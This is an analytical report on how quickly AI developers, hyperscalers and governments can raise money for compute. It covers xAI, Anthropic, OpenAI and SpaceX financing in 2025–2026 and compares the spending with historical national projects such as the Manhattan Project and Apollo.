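This was an enormous jump for xAI, but the company had started well behind, so its spending let it catch up while the frontier moved at its usual pace. When Colossus took the record in September 2024, it was only a quarter larger than the previous record holder, a Google site with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since then. Colossus was almost exactly on that trend line in September 2024 and less than 20 per cent above it in February 2025. This is partly because Colossus supplied two of the first points for the line, but Grok 4 was also about on the 4x trend from GPT-4.

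xAI could have gone further with the chips it had. Grok 4's training would fill a cluster of 200,000 H100s for only about 51 days. A run at the nine-month economic limit would have been five times larger and clearly above the trend, but competitors would have released newer models in the meantime.

The cluster did not keep xAI ahead of its rivals. At the end of 2025 the company had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million, and Epoch AI thinks xAI was probably fifth among the leading developers. By May 2026, xAI had become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The price is $1.25 billion a month through 2029, according to a SpaceX filing cited in Windows Report's *Anthropic Reportedly Paying SpaceX $15 Billion Per Year*. That comes to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic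 spent on compute in all of 2025.

Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had a million or more at the end of 2025. The rental deal could therefore increase Anthropic's computing power by up to 30 per cent. Renting existing chips can be faster than building a data centre, provided that their owner is willing to give them up, but it doesn't add to the world's total capacity.

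### Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic

Individual developers' spending has grown much faster than hyperscaler capex. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending was growing about 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI reportedly spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025.

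The two companies can increase their compute faster than the hyperscalers that supply them because they started with a small share of the world's chips and have been taking a larger one. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20 per cent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. It gives the example of two developers that start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent after five, and from then on they can grow only about as fast as the total.

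OpenAI reported that the data centres it rents used 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work with the same power, so Epoch AI converts these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or growth of roughly 4x a year. Although OpenAI set off the investment wave, its computing power grew about as fast as frontier training compute was growing before ChatGPT.

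Anthropic came closer to a surge in 2026. Its compute spending was around $3 billion in the first quarter, was reportedly set to double in the second and reached nearly $10 billion in the third. Spending thus rose about 3.2-fold in half a year, whereas at Anthropic's usual growth rate of 4x a year it would have doubled. The extra factor of 1.6 equals about four months of growth at the usual rate. Public data do not show how much of the extra computing power went into training and how much into serving customers.

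## How fast companies can raise money for compute

A developer that wanted to spend $500 billion on compute in a year, ten times what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026, would have to combine several sources of funding. It could spend its own cash immediately. A large listed company can sell bonds or shares within days, but going public takes months. Leases financed by outside lenders are slower still, because the money arrives along with the hardware. By late 2026 companies were using all of these sources, and three of the four biggest hyperscalers could no longer pay for their capex with the cash their businesses generated.

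### Cash from the business

Hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres mainly out of operating cash flow, the cash a company's business brings in before it invests any of it. They can spend this money immediately and without an outside investor's agreement, but it grows only as fast as the business does. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported by The Decoder, operating cash flow at the big four hyperscalers and Oracle was growing about 23 per cent a year, about a third as fast as capital expenditure (capex). In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capex would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter.

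Capex exceeded operating cash flow at three of the companies that quarter. Free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua. A year earlier the three had a combined surplus of $36.4 billion. Their operations generated about $117 billion in cash during the quarter, which covered a little over 70 per cent of their roughly $162 billion in capex. Microsoft was the exception, with a surplus of $18.6 billion.

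A Reuters article in Business Standard, *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026), gives the same figure for Meta's free cash flow and says it is the company's first negative one in over a decade. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow for the past twelve months went from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

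AI developers have much less cash flow to draw on. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, after it had paid for its compute, according to prospectus figures reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That amount would pay for about a tenth of a one-gigawatt data centre, so a developer that wants to grow quickly needs outside funding.

### Bonds and new shares

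A company with a strong credit rating can raise money by selling bonds nearly as quickly as it can use cash it already has. In October 2025 Meta announced a sale of at least $25 billion in bonds, one day after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced higher AI spending. Investors expected the longest bonds, which run 40 years, to pay about 1.4 percentage points more than US government debt, according to *Meta set to raise $25 bn in its biggest-ever bond sale* (Singh, 2025). Meta's shares fell by as much as 14 per cent on the day it announced the sale.

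By early June 2026 the big four and Oracle had raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares, more than twice their total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Their credit ratings limit how much they can borrow, since each new bond adds interest that a company must pay whether or not its AI business succeeds. At the end of September Meta had about $81 billion of long-term debt and $82 billion of cash and securities.

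Anthropic pays more to borrow. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, the level at which rating agencies consider a borrower fairly safe. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much lower-rated debt they hold.

New shares never have to be repaid, but they leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. The amounts companies announce can also be much larger than the cash they soon receive. Meta's plan of October 2026 was for up to $95 billion. Meta (2026) set out the parts:

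- About $12.5 billion comes from preferred stock, which Meta sells for cash now and which later converts into ordinary shares.
- About $22.5 billion comes from forward sales. Banks sell the shares to investors now, but Meta gets its money only when it settles the agreements later.
- About $60 billion would come from selling shares gradually on the stock market. Meta has no agreement for this yet, and the selling cannot begin until a new class of shares starts trading, probably in early 2027.

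Meta was therefore due to quickly receive only about 13 per cent of the total. The new shares have no votes, so Meta can sell them without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

Alphabet had announced an $80 billion fundraising by early June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and later increased it to $84.75 billion. Some reports in autumn listed this sale, at about $85 billion, next to Meta's as if both were new plans.

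A company not yet on the stock market needs longer. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US regulator on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It published the prospectus on 26 October and set the share price on 18 November, five and a half months after submitting the draft. The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to its founders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An option for the banks to buy more shares could lift the total to about $93.5 billion. SpaceX, which had listed in June, raised $86 billion, including the same kind of option.

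The price investors will accept is the main limit on a share sale. Reports before Anthropic's offering put its value at up to $2 trillion and the amount it would raise at up to $100 billion. It accepted a valuation of $1.5 trillion after AI shares fell. Investors still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Investors who expect to get only part of an order often ask for more than they want, so these orders don't show that Anthropic could have raised over $500 billion. But the share price rose 34 per cent on the first day, so the company could probably have raised somewhat more.

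Some of this money comes from companies that sell chips. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's. A supplier can use its profits this way to help a customer buy more chips, which speeds up a surge. But a fall in demand for chips would then hurt the customer and the supplier at the same time.

### Private credit and long contracts

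In private credit, investment funds, insurers and similar institutions negotiate loans directly with the borrower instead of buying bonds on the open market. In AI, the borrower is often a separate company that owns a single project. In October 2025, for example, investors lent $27 billion for a Meta data centre in Louisiana in which the investment firm Blue Owl holds 80 per cent. In July 2026 Meta made a similar arrangement for a $14 billion site in El Paso, Texas. Funds managed by BlackRock own 80 per cent of it and Meta owns the rest, according to The Tribune's *Meta targets up to USD 95 billion in capital offerings* (2026).

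A developer can also rent compute from a cloud provider, which must then raise the capital. This is fast for the developer because it pays nothing until it receives the capacity. Anthropic's prospectus lists contracts worth $630 billion, about 70 per cent of which the company cannot cancel. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* put the total at up to $807 billion. The figures differ partly because some agreements are conditional or depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver.

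These totals include spending that is years away, since the cloud agreements run for seven to ten years. If all the contracts ran that long, $630 billion would average $63 billion to $90 billion a year.

### How lenders paid for Anthropic's buildout

In November 2025 Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in American data centres and chips, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the plan, almost none of which Anthropic borrowed directly. About $34.5 billion was for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings.

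The chips are more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, mounted in racks. The financing works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the racks for five years.
2. A company created for this one deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows money from investors. Funds managed by Apollo, a large private lender, lead the group.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
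5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers what most of the lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

Broadcom agreed to this because it benefits when customers use more TPUs. The separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, keeps the lease, the racks and the debt together, so lenders can see what they are lending against. They have to judge Anthropic's ability to keep paying, but not the rest of its business.

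The debt has three parts, or tranches, which carry different risks. If money runs short, investors in the first two get paid before those in the third.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The interest rates give a rough idea of what the guarantee is worth. Lenders wanted 2.75 percentage points more for tranche B than for A2, or about $660 million a year on a loan of A2's size. Part of that difference compensates tranche B's lenders for being paid last, so Epoch AI treats the full difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support. Some investors were willing to lend against Anthropic's promises and the racks alone, through tranche B, but they supplied only 13 per cent of the money.

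The buildings are financed in a similar way. At five sites, project companies borrowed a total of $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google will cover part of the loss. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google received rights to shares in the developer, TeraWulf, in return for its guarantee. The interest rate on the debt there is still 7.75 per cent, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

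Lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, roughly $2.2 billion at a time, as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. They lend in stages because the racks are their security, and they could not sell a rack that does not exist yet if Anthropic defaulted. A late delivery therefore delays the loan, and signing a second deal of the same size would not bring the racks any sooner.

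Amazon, too, has tied its lending to compute deliveries. Its credit facility for Anthropic becomes available as Amazon meets delivery milestones, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Companies can raise construction loans further in advance. Investors lent the $15.2 billion before building began, based on the sites and the expected rent. A company planning a surge can therefore borrow early for land, power and buildings, which made up about 30 per cent of the debt in this case. However, it can raise this type of finance for chips only as fast as it can get the chips.

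Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, because lenders backed such a large project for a developer with so little revenue. The timing weakens that argument somewhat, because the lenders were still arranging the chip debt in early June 2026, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse, and by May Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. So at least 70 per cent of the debt came from investors who could see that growth.

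It is also unclear how much debt Broadcom can guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone describe the deal as the first on a platform that could finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At this deal's price per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of racks would require up to $690 billion of debt. If Broadcom backed all of it on the same terms and its customers stopped paying, it could owe up to $580 billion. That would most likely happen in a slump that also hurt Broadcom's own sales.

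### The market reaction of October 2026

Investors became more cautious when the hyperscalers published their third-quarter results at the end of October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day, cutting its market value by about $500 billion. Amazon's fell by about 7 per cent and Meta's by 6 per cent. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the combined loss at $900 billion and argues that, for the first time since ChatGPT's release, investors were weighing the cost of capital against the returns.

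Capex was only part of the reason. Growth in Google's search revenue had slowed from 17 to 12 per cent in one quarter, and Amazon's profit forecast for the holiday season was below what analysts expected. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 per cent after its results beat expectations, even though it was also spending heavily on AI. SpaceX's shares had also risen the week before, when it announced a steep increase in capex and a surge in revenue. Investors seem to have objected mainly to heavy spending at companies whose other businesses were weakening.

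A company can keep spending after its share price falls, but raising money by issuing new shares becomes more expensive. At the lower price, Alphabet would have to issue about 15 per cent more shares to raise the same amount. Raising money is harder for Nebius, a smaller cloud company. It plans to spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, more than its market value, according to the German investors' guide *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Its shares fell about 11 per cent after it reported its results.

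Hyperscalers plan to spend even more in 2027. The same guide reports that Alphabet has signalled capex of more than $300 billion, compared with about $200 billion in 2026, and that Amazon expects to spend well above this year's $220 billion. But analysts expect the group's capex to grow more slowly. In Vanguard's series, hyperscaler capex grows 1.9x in 2026 and about 1.4x in 2027, to $1.1 trillion, and then almost levels off.

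Anthropic's share sale came three weeks after the October falls, during another bad week for technology shares. Its success suggests that investors were still funding AI companies but had become choosier about which ones.

### SpaceX's plan for 2027

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, may have the steepest rise in capex of any very large company. Kiplinger's *SpaceX’s Vision of the Future Requires Sky-High Spending* (2026) puts its capex at $21 billion in 2025. It spent $48.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expected to spend another $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, for a total of $83 billion to $88 billion, or about four times as much as in 2025. These totals include rockets and satellites, but AI accounted for $16.4 billion of the $19.6 billion it spent in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026).

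Finance.ua cites a Financial Times report that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is the top of SpaceX's own guidance. The 2027 figure is harder to confirm because the target SpaceX gave investors in October was for capacity. It expects to have about 3 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2026 and to add about 10 more in 2027. Analysts have made their own estimates of the cost.

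| Estimate | 2026 | 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, before the October results | Nearly $70 billion | Nearly $200 billion | 2.9x |
| Financial Times | $88 billion | $278 billion | 3.2x |
| UBS, cost of reaching 13 gigawatts | $83–88 billion (guidance) | About $350 billion | About 4x |

The Tribune's *SpaceX targets 13 GW of AI computing capacity by 2027* (2026) reports the UBS estimate. The estimate covers the cost of reaching the target, and SpaceX could pay some of that outside 2027, so a fourfold increase is closer to a maximum. The increase also looks less abrupt by quarter. At the end of 2026 SpaceX will already be spending at a rate of $140 billion to $160 billion a year, and $278 billion would be a little under twice that.

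SpaceX has not yet raised the money to spend $278 billion in 2027. It had $51 billion of net cash at the end of September, and in October an Apollo affiliate agreed to buy about $40 billion of chips and servers and lease them to the company. Even if SpaceX kept all of that for 2027, it would need another $187 billion from customers or investors, which is more than twice what its record listing raised. In *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026), the British investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown thinks SpaceX will have to raise more cash within six months but, on an optimistic view, could fund its own spending by 2028.

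The plan depends heavily on customers. Google and Anthropic both rent capacity from SpaceX, which expects revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter of 2027. Musk has suggested that rents may rise enough for new hardware to pay for itself in about six months. If so, each data centre could help pay for the next within the same year. But Business Day's *Terrestrial AI infrastructure, not space, will drive SpaceX growth this decade* (2026) reports that the contracts contain termination provisions, so analysts do not count on the income lasting.

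It is also unclear whether anyone can build 10 gigawatts in a year. According to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*, the research firm SemiAnalysis considers the target achievable and has identified sites for more than 9 gigawatts, of which 3.6 gigawatts are under construction. For now, SpaceX's fourfold rise in 2026 is firmer evidence than its plan for 2027.

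### What Anthropic and OpenAI could spend

At the end of June 2026 Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Zvi. By then it had spent very little of what investors had given it. The share sale brings its cash and short-term investments to about $211 billion.

Anthropic's compute cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, so the total for the year should be around $30 billion. Its reserves are about seven times that, so it could raise its compute spending roughly sevenfold if it spent all of them on compute in a single year and paid its other costs from revenue.

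Anthropic would be taking an enormous risk if it spent all its reserves at once. Its customers can reduce their use of its models or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, while the compute contracts it cannot cancel come to about $441 billion. The reserves also help persuade suppliers and lenders that Anthropic can meet its commitments, so spending them all would make further borrowing harder.

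OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Until then, it depends on private investors, revenue and the capital its cloud providers can raise. Its compute bill is also larger than Anthropic's, so the same amount of new money would increase that bill by a smaller multiple.

### How far spending could rise in one year

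A reasonable upper range for growth in a leading company's compute spending seems to be 3x to 5x in a year. OpenAI's has been growing about 3x a year and Anthropic's about 4x. SpaceX's grew about 4x in 2026, helped by what was then the largest share offering in history. The 5x figure leaves a little room above these cases. A developer with reserves like Anthropic's could perhaps reach 7x, but only once. Small companies can grow faster, as xAI did in 2024.

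The rise is much smaller when measured against a company's own plans. Anthropic's usual growth would take its compute bill from $30 billion to about $120 billion in 2027. A fivefold rise would bring the bill to only 1.25 times that amount, and a sevenfold rise to 1.75 times. On this evidence, private finance could lift a leading developer's spending to perhaps twice its plan in one year, but ten times would be far out of reach.

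The same limit would apply to renting. If Anthropic's lease payments repay the $34.5 billion for its racks over five years at about 6 per cent interest, they come to roughly $8 billion a year. On those terms, each extra dollar of annual rent requires more than four dollars of upfront capital. For OpenAI to increase its annual rent from $50 billion to $500 billion, its suppliers would have to raise about $1.9 trillion for chips alone, well above the $1.1 trillion that analysts expect all the hyperscalers to spend on capex in 2027. At the higher rents of late 2026, OpenAI would get fewer chips for the same money, so its suppliers would need less capital.

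The sector as a whole has less room to grow quickly than a single developer does, because AI capex is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI argues that it would take "dramatic economic changes" to speed up compute production enough for the whole sector to grow like a single developer. The 1.4x growth that analysts expect for 2027 is the low end of a plausible range for the sector.

A rough budget for the big four gives a high-end estimate of the money available. Their businesses brought in up to $181 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $725 billion a year. Growth of 23 per cent would raise that to around $890 billion in 2027. If they and Oracle also kept selling bonds and shares at the pace of early 2026, they would raise about $580 billion more. The total would be nearly $1.5 trillion, about twice the big four's capex in 2026. Dividends and debt repayments would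 take some of this money, while private credit and leases would add to it.

The sector could therefore raise its spending to about 1.4 to 2 times the current level within a year. Since capex has been growing about 1.7x a year, even a doubling would put it at about 1.2 times the trend level. The gap can be larger against forecasts. Analysts began 2026 expecting AI capex of about $485 billion and had raised that to about $730 billion by July, according to Reuters figures cited by The Next Web (2026). Companies had found the money for 1.5 times the budget analysts expected in January.

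## How fast governments and state funds can raise money for compute

Private investors could perhaps double a leading developer's planned compute spending in one year. A government can increase spending further, because it can raise taxes, borrow more cheaply than any company and spend without expecting a profit. The United States has paid for sudden technical projects before, and their budgets give an idea of how much money a country will raise for one purpose and how quickly.

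### What earlier national projects cost at their peak

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Each cost about 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in its most expensive year, according to Stine's (2009) report for the Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

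Share of GDP is a better measure of these projects' scale than cost adjusted only for inflation. In today's money, the whole Manhattan Project cost less than Amazon now spends on capex in two months, but the US economy was much smaller in the 1940s, so the country gave up more to pay for it. US GDP was running at $32.5 trillion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*, so 0.4 per cent of GDP is now $130 billion a year.

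| Spending | Peak share of US GDP | Time to reach the peak | Same share of GDP in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% | About 3 years, from 1942 | $130 billion a year |
| Apollo alone | 0.4% | 5 years, from 1961 | $130 billion a year |
| All of NASA | 0.6% to 0.8% | 5 years, from 1961 | $195–260 billion a year |
| All federal research and development | Almost 2% | About a decade, to 1964 | $650 billion a year |
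| Military spending, Second World War | About 38% | 4 years, from 1940 | $12.3 trillion a year |

The research figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office and the wartime figure from the federal government's historical budget tables. The dollar amounts are already slightly too low because GDP before adjusting for inflation grew at an annual rate of 5.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

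Estimates of Apollo's share of GDP depend on how much of NASA's budget they include. NASA received $4.5 billion in 1966, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. If $3.0 billion was 0.4 per cent of GDP, $4.5 billion was about 0.6 per cent. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, Epoch AI, 2025) puts NASA's peak at 0.8 per cent, probably because it includes parts of NASA's budget that the $4.5 billion omits.

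Stine's date of 1946 for the Manhattan Project's peak year looks like a mistake. By her figures, the project took 1.0 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP that year, which implies that federal spending was about 40 per cent of GDP. That fits 1944 and 1945, but by 1946 the war was over and federal spending had fallen to about a quarter of GDP.

The Manhattan Project is also a precedent for a government spending more than ten times what it planned. The first estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The final cost was $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much, though it covered two more years. The War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking questions. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the department what Stine calls essentially a "blank check", though they knew almost nothing about the project.

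During World War II, US military spending roughly quadrupled in fiscal year 1941 and again in 1942. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing at about the same rate, but from a far smaller base.

### AI investment as a share of GDP

By early 2026 the United States was investing 1.4 per cent of its GDP in computing infrastructure, twice the share before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is about $450 billion a year, but it includes servers and office computers that companies would have bought anyway. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI accounted for about 0.8 per cent of GDP, or $255 billion a year.

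She gets this figure by extending the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and attributing everything above it to AI. She then adds data centre construction and an estimate for networking equipment. The method underestimates AI spending if companies have cut their spending on ordinary computers to pay for AI, and overestimates it if spending on ordinary computers has also accelerated.

Epoch AI gives a much larger figure, about 3 per cent, by comparing global AI capex, nearly $1 trillion a year, with the US economy. The comparison shows the scale of the spending, but companies spend part of the money in other countries, so 3 per cent is not the share of US output that goes to AI. The same sum is almost 1 per cent of world output.

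Location and timing explain much of the difference. In its networking estimate, Epoch AI assumes that about 70 per cent of the spending is in the United States, in line with where the hyperscalers invest. The US figures are also for the first quarter, and capex growing 1.7x a year rises by about half over the next three quarters. Adjusting $1 trillion for both gives roughly $470 billion, or 1.5 per cent of GDP.

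That is still nearly twice Juniewicz's figure for AI alone, and the rest of the gap probably comes from what each measure counts. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that hyperscaler capex includes some spending unrelated to AI but excludes data centres leased from other owners. National statistics can count those data centres whoever owns them, but Juniewicz's measure excludes public investment.

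None of these percentages measures AI's contribution to US economic growth, because much of the hardware is imported and GDP calculations subtract imports. Soto and colleagues find that in quarters when computer imports rose sharply, the increase offset much of the investment's effect on growth.

### How a national project compares with company budgets

Companies already spend more on AI than a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's would provide. Amazon's planned capex for 2026 equals about 0.7 per cent of US GDP, although not all of it is for AI. As a share of GDP, worldwide AI capex is nearly eight times the Manhattan Project's peak and about four times NASA's.

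In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a US project with NASA's peak share of GDP, then worth $244 billion a year, could put the largest training run about two years ahead of schedule. But they also projected that US buyers would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware without such a project. Much of the estimated gain therefore came from pooling several owners' chips in one project rather than from extra money.

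If a government added its money to what companies spend, a budget the size of the Manhattan Project's would raise worldwide AI capex by 13 per cent, and one the size of NASA's in the Apollo era would raise it by 26 per cent. At growth of 1.7x a year, these increases equal about three and five months of ordinary growth. A government project would therefore raise the industry's total only modestly, unless it was much larger than either of these.

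The US government could raise $500 billion for a single developer in a year, which private finance could not do. That sum is ten times OpenAI's planned compute budget for 2026 and equals 1.5 per cent of US GDP. This is about twice NASA's peak share of GDP, but less than the share the government spent on all research and development in 1964.

If OpenAI rented that much compute, however, its suppliers would need about $1.9 trillion upfront. That is almost 6 per cent of GDP, three times the share spent on research at its 1964 peak. A government would have to treat AI almost as a war effort to provide that much money.

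US military spending in the Second World War took a share of GDP only about twelve times that of AI capex today. At growth of 1.7x a year, AI capex would reach that share in less than five years. It is very unlikely to take as much of the economy as the war did, so there is little room left for repeated increases. US military spending could grow more than twentyfold as a share of GDP from 1940 because it started at less than 2 per cent.

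### Railways and telecoms

Private investors have paid for booms of this size before. US railway investment averaged 2.2 per cent of GDP from 1870 to 1890, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). The same share of GDP today would be about $715 billion a year. Government spending on the highway programme averaged 1.1 per cent of GDP from 1956 to 1973.

The telecoms boom grew more slowly than AI investment has. Listed US telecoms companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, an increase of about 21 per cent a year. At its peak, this spending was about 1.2 per cent of GDP. When the industry crashed in 2002, customers were using less than 3 per cent of its fibre-optic lines.

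Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that AI investment in the United States will average 3.6 per cent of GDP from 2025 to 2032, more than in any earlier infrastructure boom he considers. He assumes companies finish 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and continue work on another 118 gigawatts. At about $41 billion per gigawatt for a complete site, total investment over the eight years comes to $10.3 trillion.

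His projection depends on a steep rise from the current level. If the first two years average about 1 per cent of GDP, the other six must average about 4.5 per cent. His figure makes more sense as the cost of completing every planned project than as a forecast, since companies often delay or cancel projects. The comparison with the railways also requires some care, because railway investment kept up its average for twenty years, while AI investment has been high for only two or three.

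Companies are spending on AI for reasons similar to those behind the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which the United States funded because it feared that Germany or the Soviet Union would succeed first. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue, which leads firms to invest more than the technology's benefits to society would justify. Fear of losing has therefore already led companies to use up some of the room that a government project would have had to increase spending.

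### How governments raised the money, and what would work for chips

The US government borrowed more than half of what it spent during the Second World War and raised most of the rest through taxes. Borrowing would be enough to fund an AI project the size of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The federal deficit was about $1.8 trillion in fiscal year 2025, so borrowing another $260 billion would increase it by about a seventh. Raising the money through taxes would take longer, because Congress would have to pass a tax increase and the revenue would then come in over several years.

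Congress can also approve very large sums quickly. In March 2020 it passed a pandemic relief law worth about $2.2 trillion, roughly 10 per cent of GDP, within weeks of the first outbreaks in the United States. Most of that money went to households and businesses that needed income, whereas a government buying chips would have to wait for them to be made.

During World War II, the United States used rationing and priority orders as well as money. It stopped civilian car production in 1942, and carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft. The Manhattan Project had a priority rating that let it obtain scarce materials before other buyers.

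Priority orders would be the easiest of these measures to apply to chips. The Defense Production Act allows the US government to put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, and Berg and Ho note that officials invoked it more than 100 times during the pandemic. Such an order changes who receives the chips but doesn't increase the number factories can make. Rationing would have a similar effect by making other customers wait.

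The wartime conversion of factories would be much harder to repeat. Carmakers could switch their plants to aircraft parts, but those plants cannot make advanced chips, and the factories that can are already supplying AI companies. Many of these factories are also outside the United States. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the most common type of computer memory, according to Soto and colleagues. They also make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The US government could press an ally to help, but it cannot order South Korean factories to do so.

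Political support may be as important as any of these powers. Stine argues that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single clear goal and responded to a threat that politicians and the public took seriously. The government was also the customer for both, so neither had to make money. Energy research after the 1973 oil embargo had several competing goals and depended on commercial success. President Jimmy Carter called the energy effort the "moral equivalent of war", but funding for energy technology peaked at only 0.1 per cent of GDP.

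### State funds in the Gulf, China, Europe and Japan

Governments outside the United States have announced large AI programmes, but many of the totals combine public money with loans, existing plans and private investment that officials hope to attract.

| Announcement | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, March 2025 | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Investment in the United States in AI, chips, energy and manufacturing |
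| European Commission, February 2025 | €200 billion | AI investment, of which €150 billion is private |
| Japan, November 2024 | At least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) by fiscal 2030 | Public support for chips and AI |
| China, May 2024 | ¥344 billion (about $47 billion) | A third national fund for the chip industry |

The Emirati pledge averages $140 billion a year, slightly more than the US would spend today if it devoted the same share of GDP as it did to the Manhattan Project. But this is roughly a quarter of the Emirates' annual GDP, and the pledge covers several industries. The country could reach the total only by drawing on its savings and bringing in outside investors.

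Those savings are in sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. In the Gulf, most of the money originally came from oil and gas. These funds can act quickly because they don't need a vote in a legislature, but their money is already invested, so a sudden large purchase means borrowing or selling something else. A large deal can also add little computing capacity. In October 2025, the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, the American investment firm BlackRock and their partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers in a deal that valued it at about $40 billion. When an existing company is sold, most of the price goes to its previous owners, though the new owners may later pay for expansion.

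Shareholders in China's third chip fund have up to ten years to pay in their money, so it could receive less than $5 billion a year. Japan's programme works out at about $10 billion a year. Together the two provide less in a year than the world now spends on AI capex in a week, and much of the money supports chip factories, which take years to add to supply. Both governments also support AI in other ways, but these two programmes are far too small to pay for a spending surge.

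The European total includes about €50 billion of public money. The Commission set aside €20 billion of the €200 billion for what it calls AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, the €20 billion would pay for a little over half a gigawatt. SpaceX plans to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027.

### Calls for a national AI project in the United States

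In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) its top recommendation. Berg and Ho report that the US Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in the first half of 2025.

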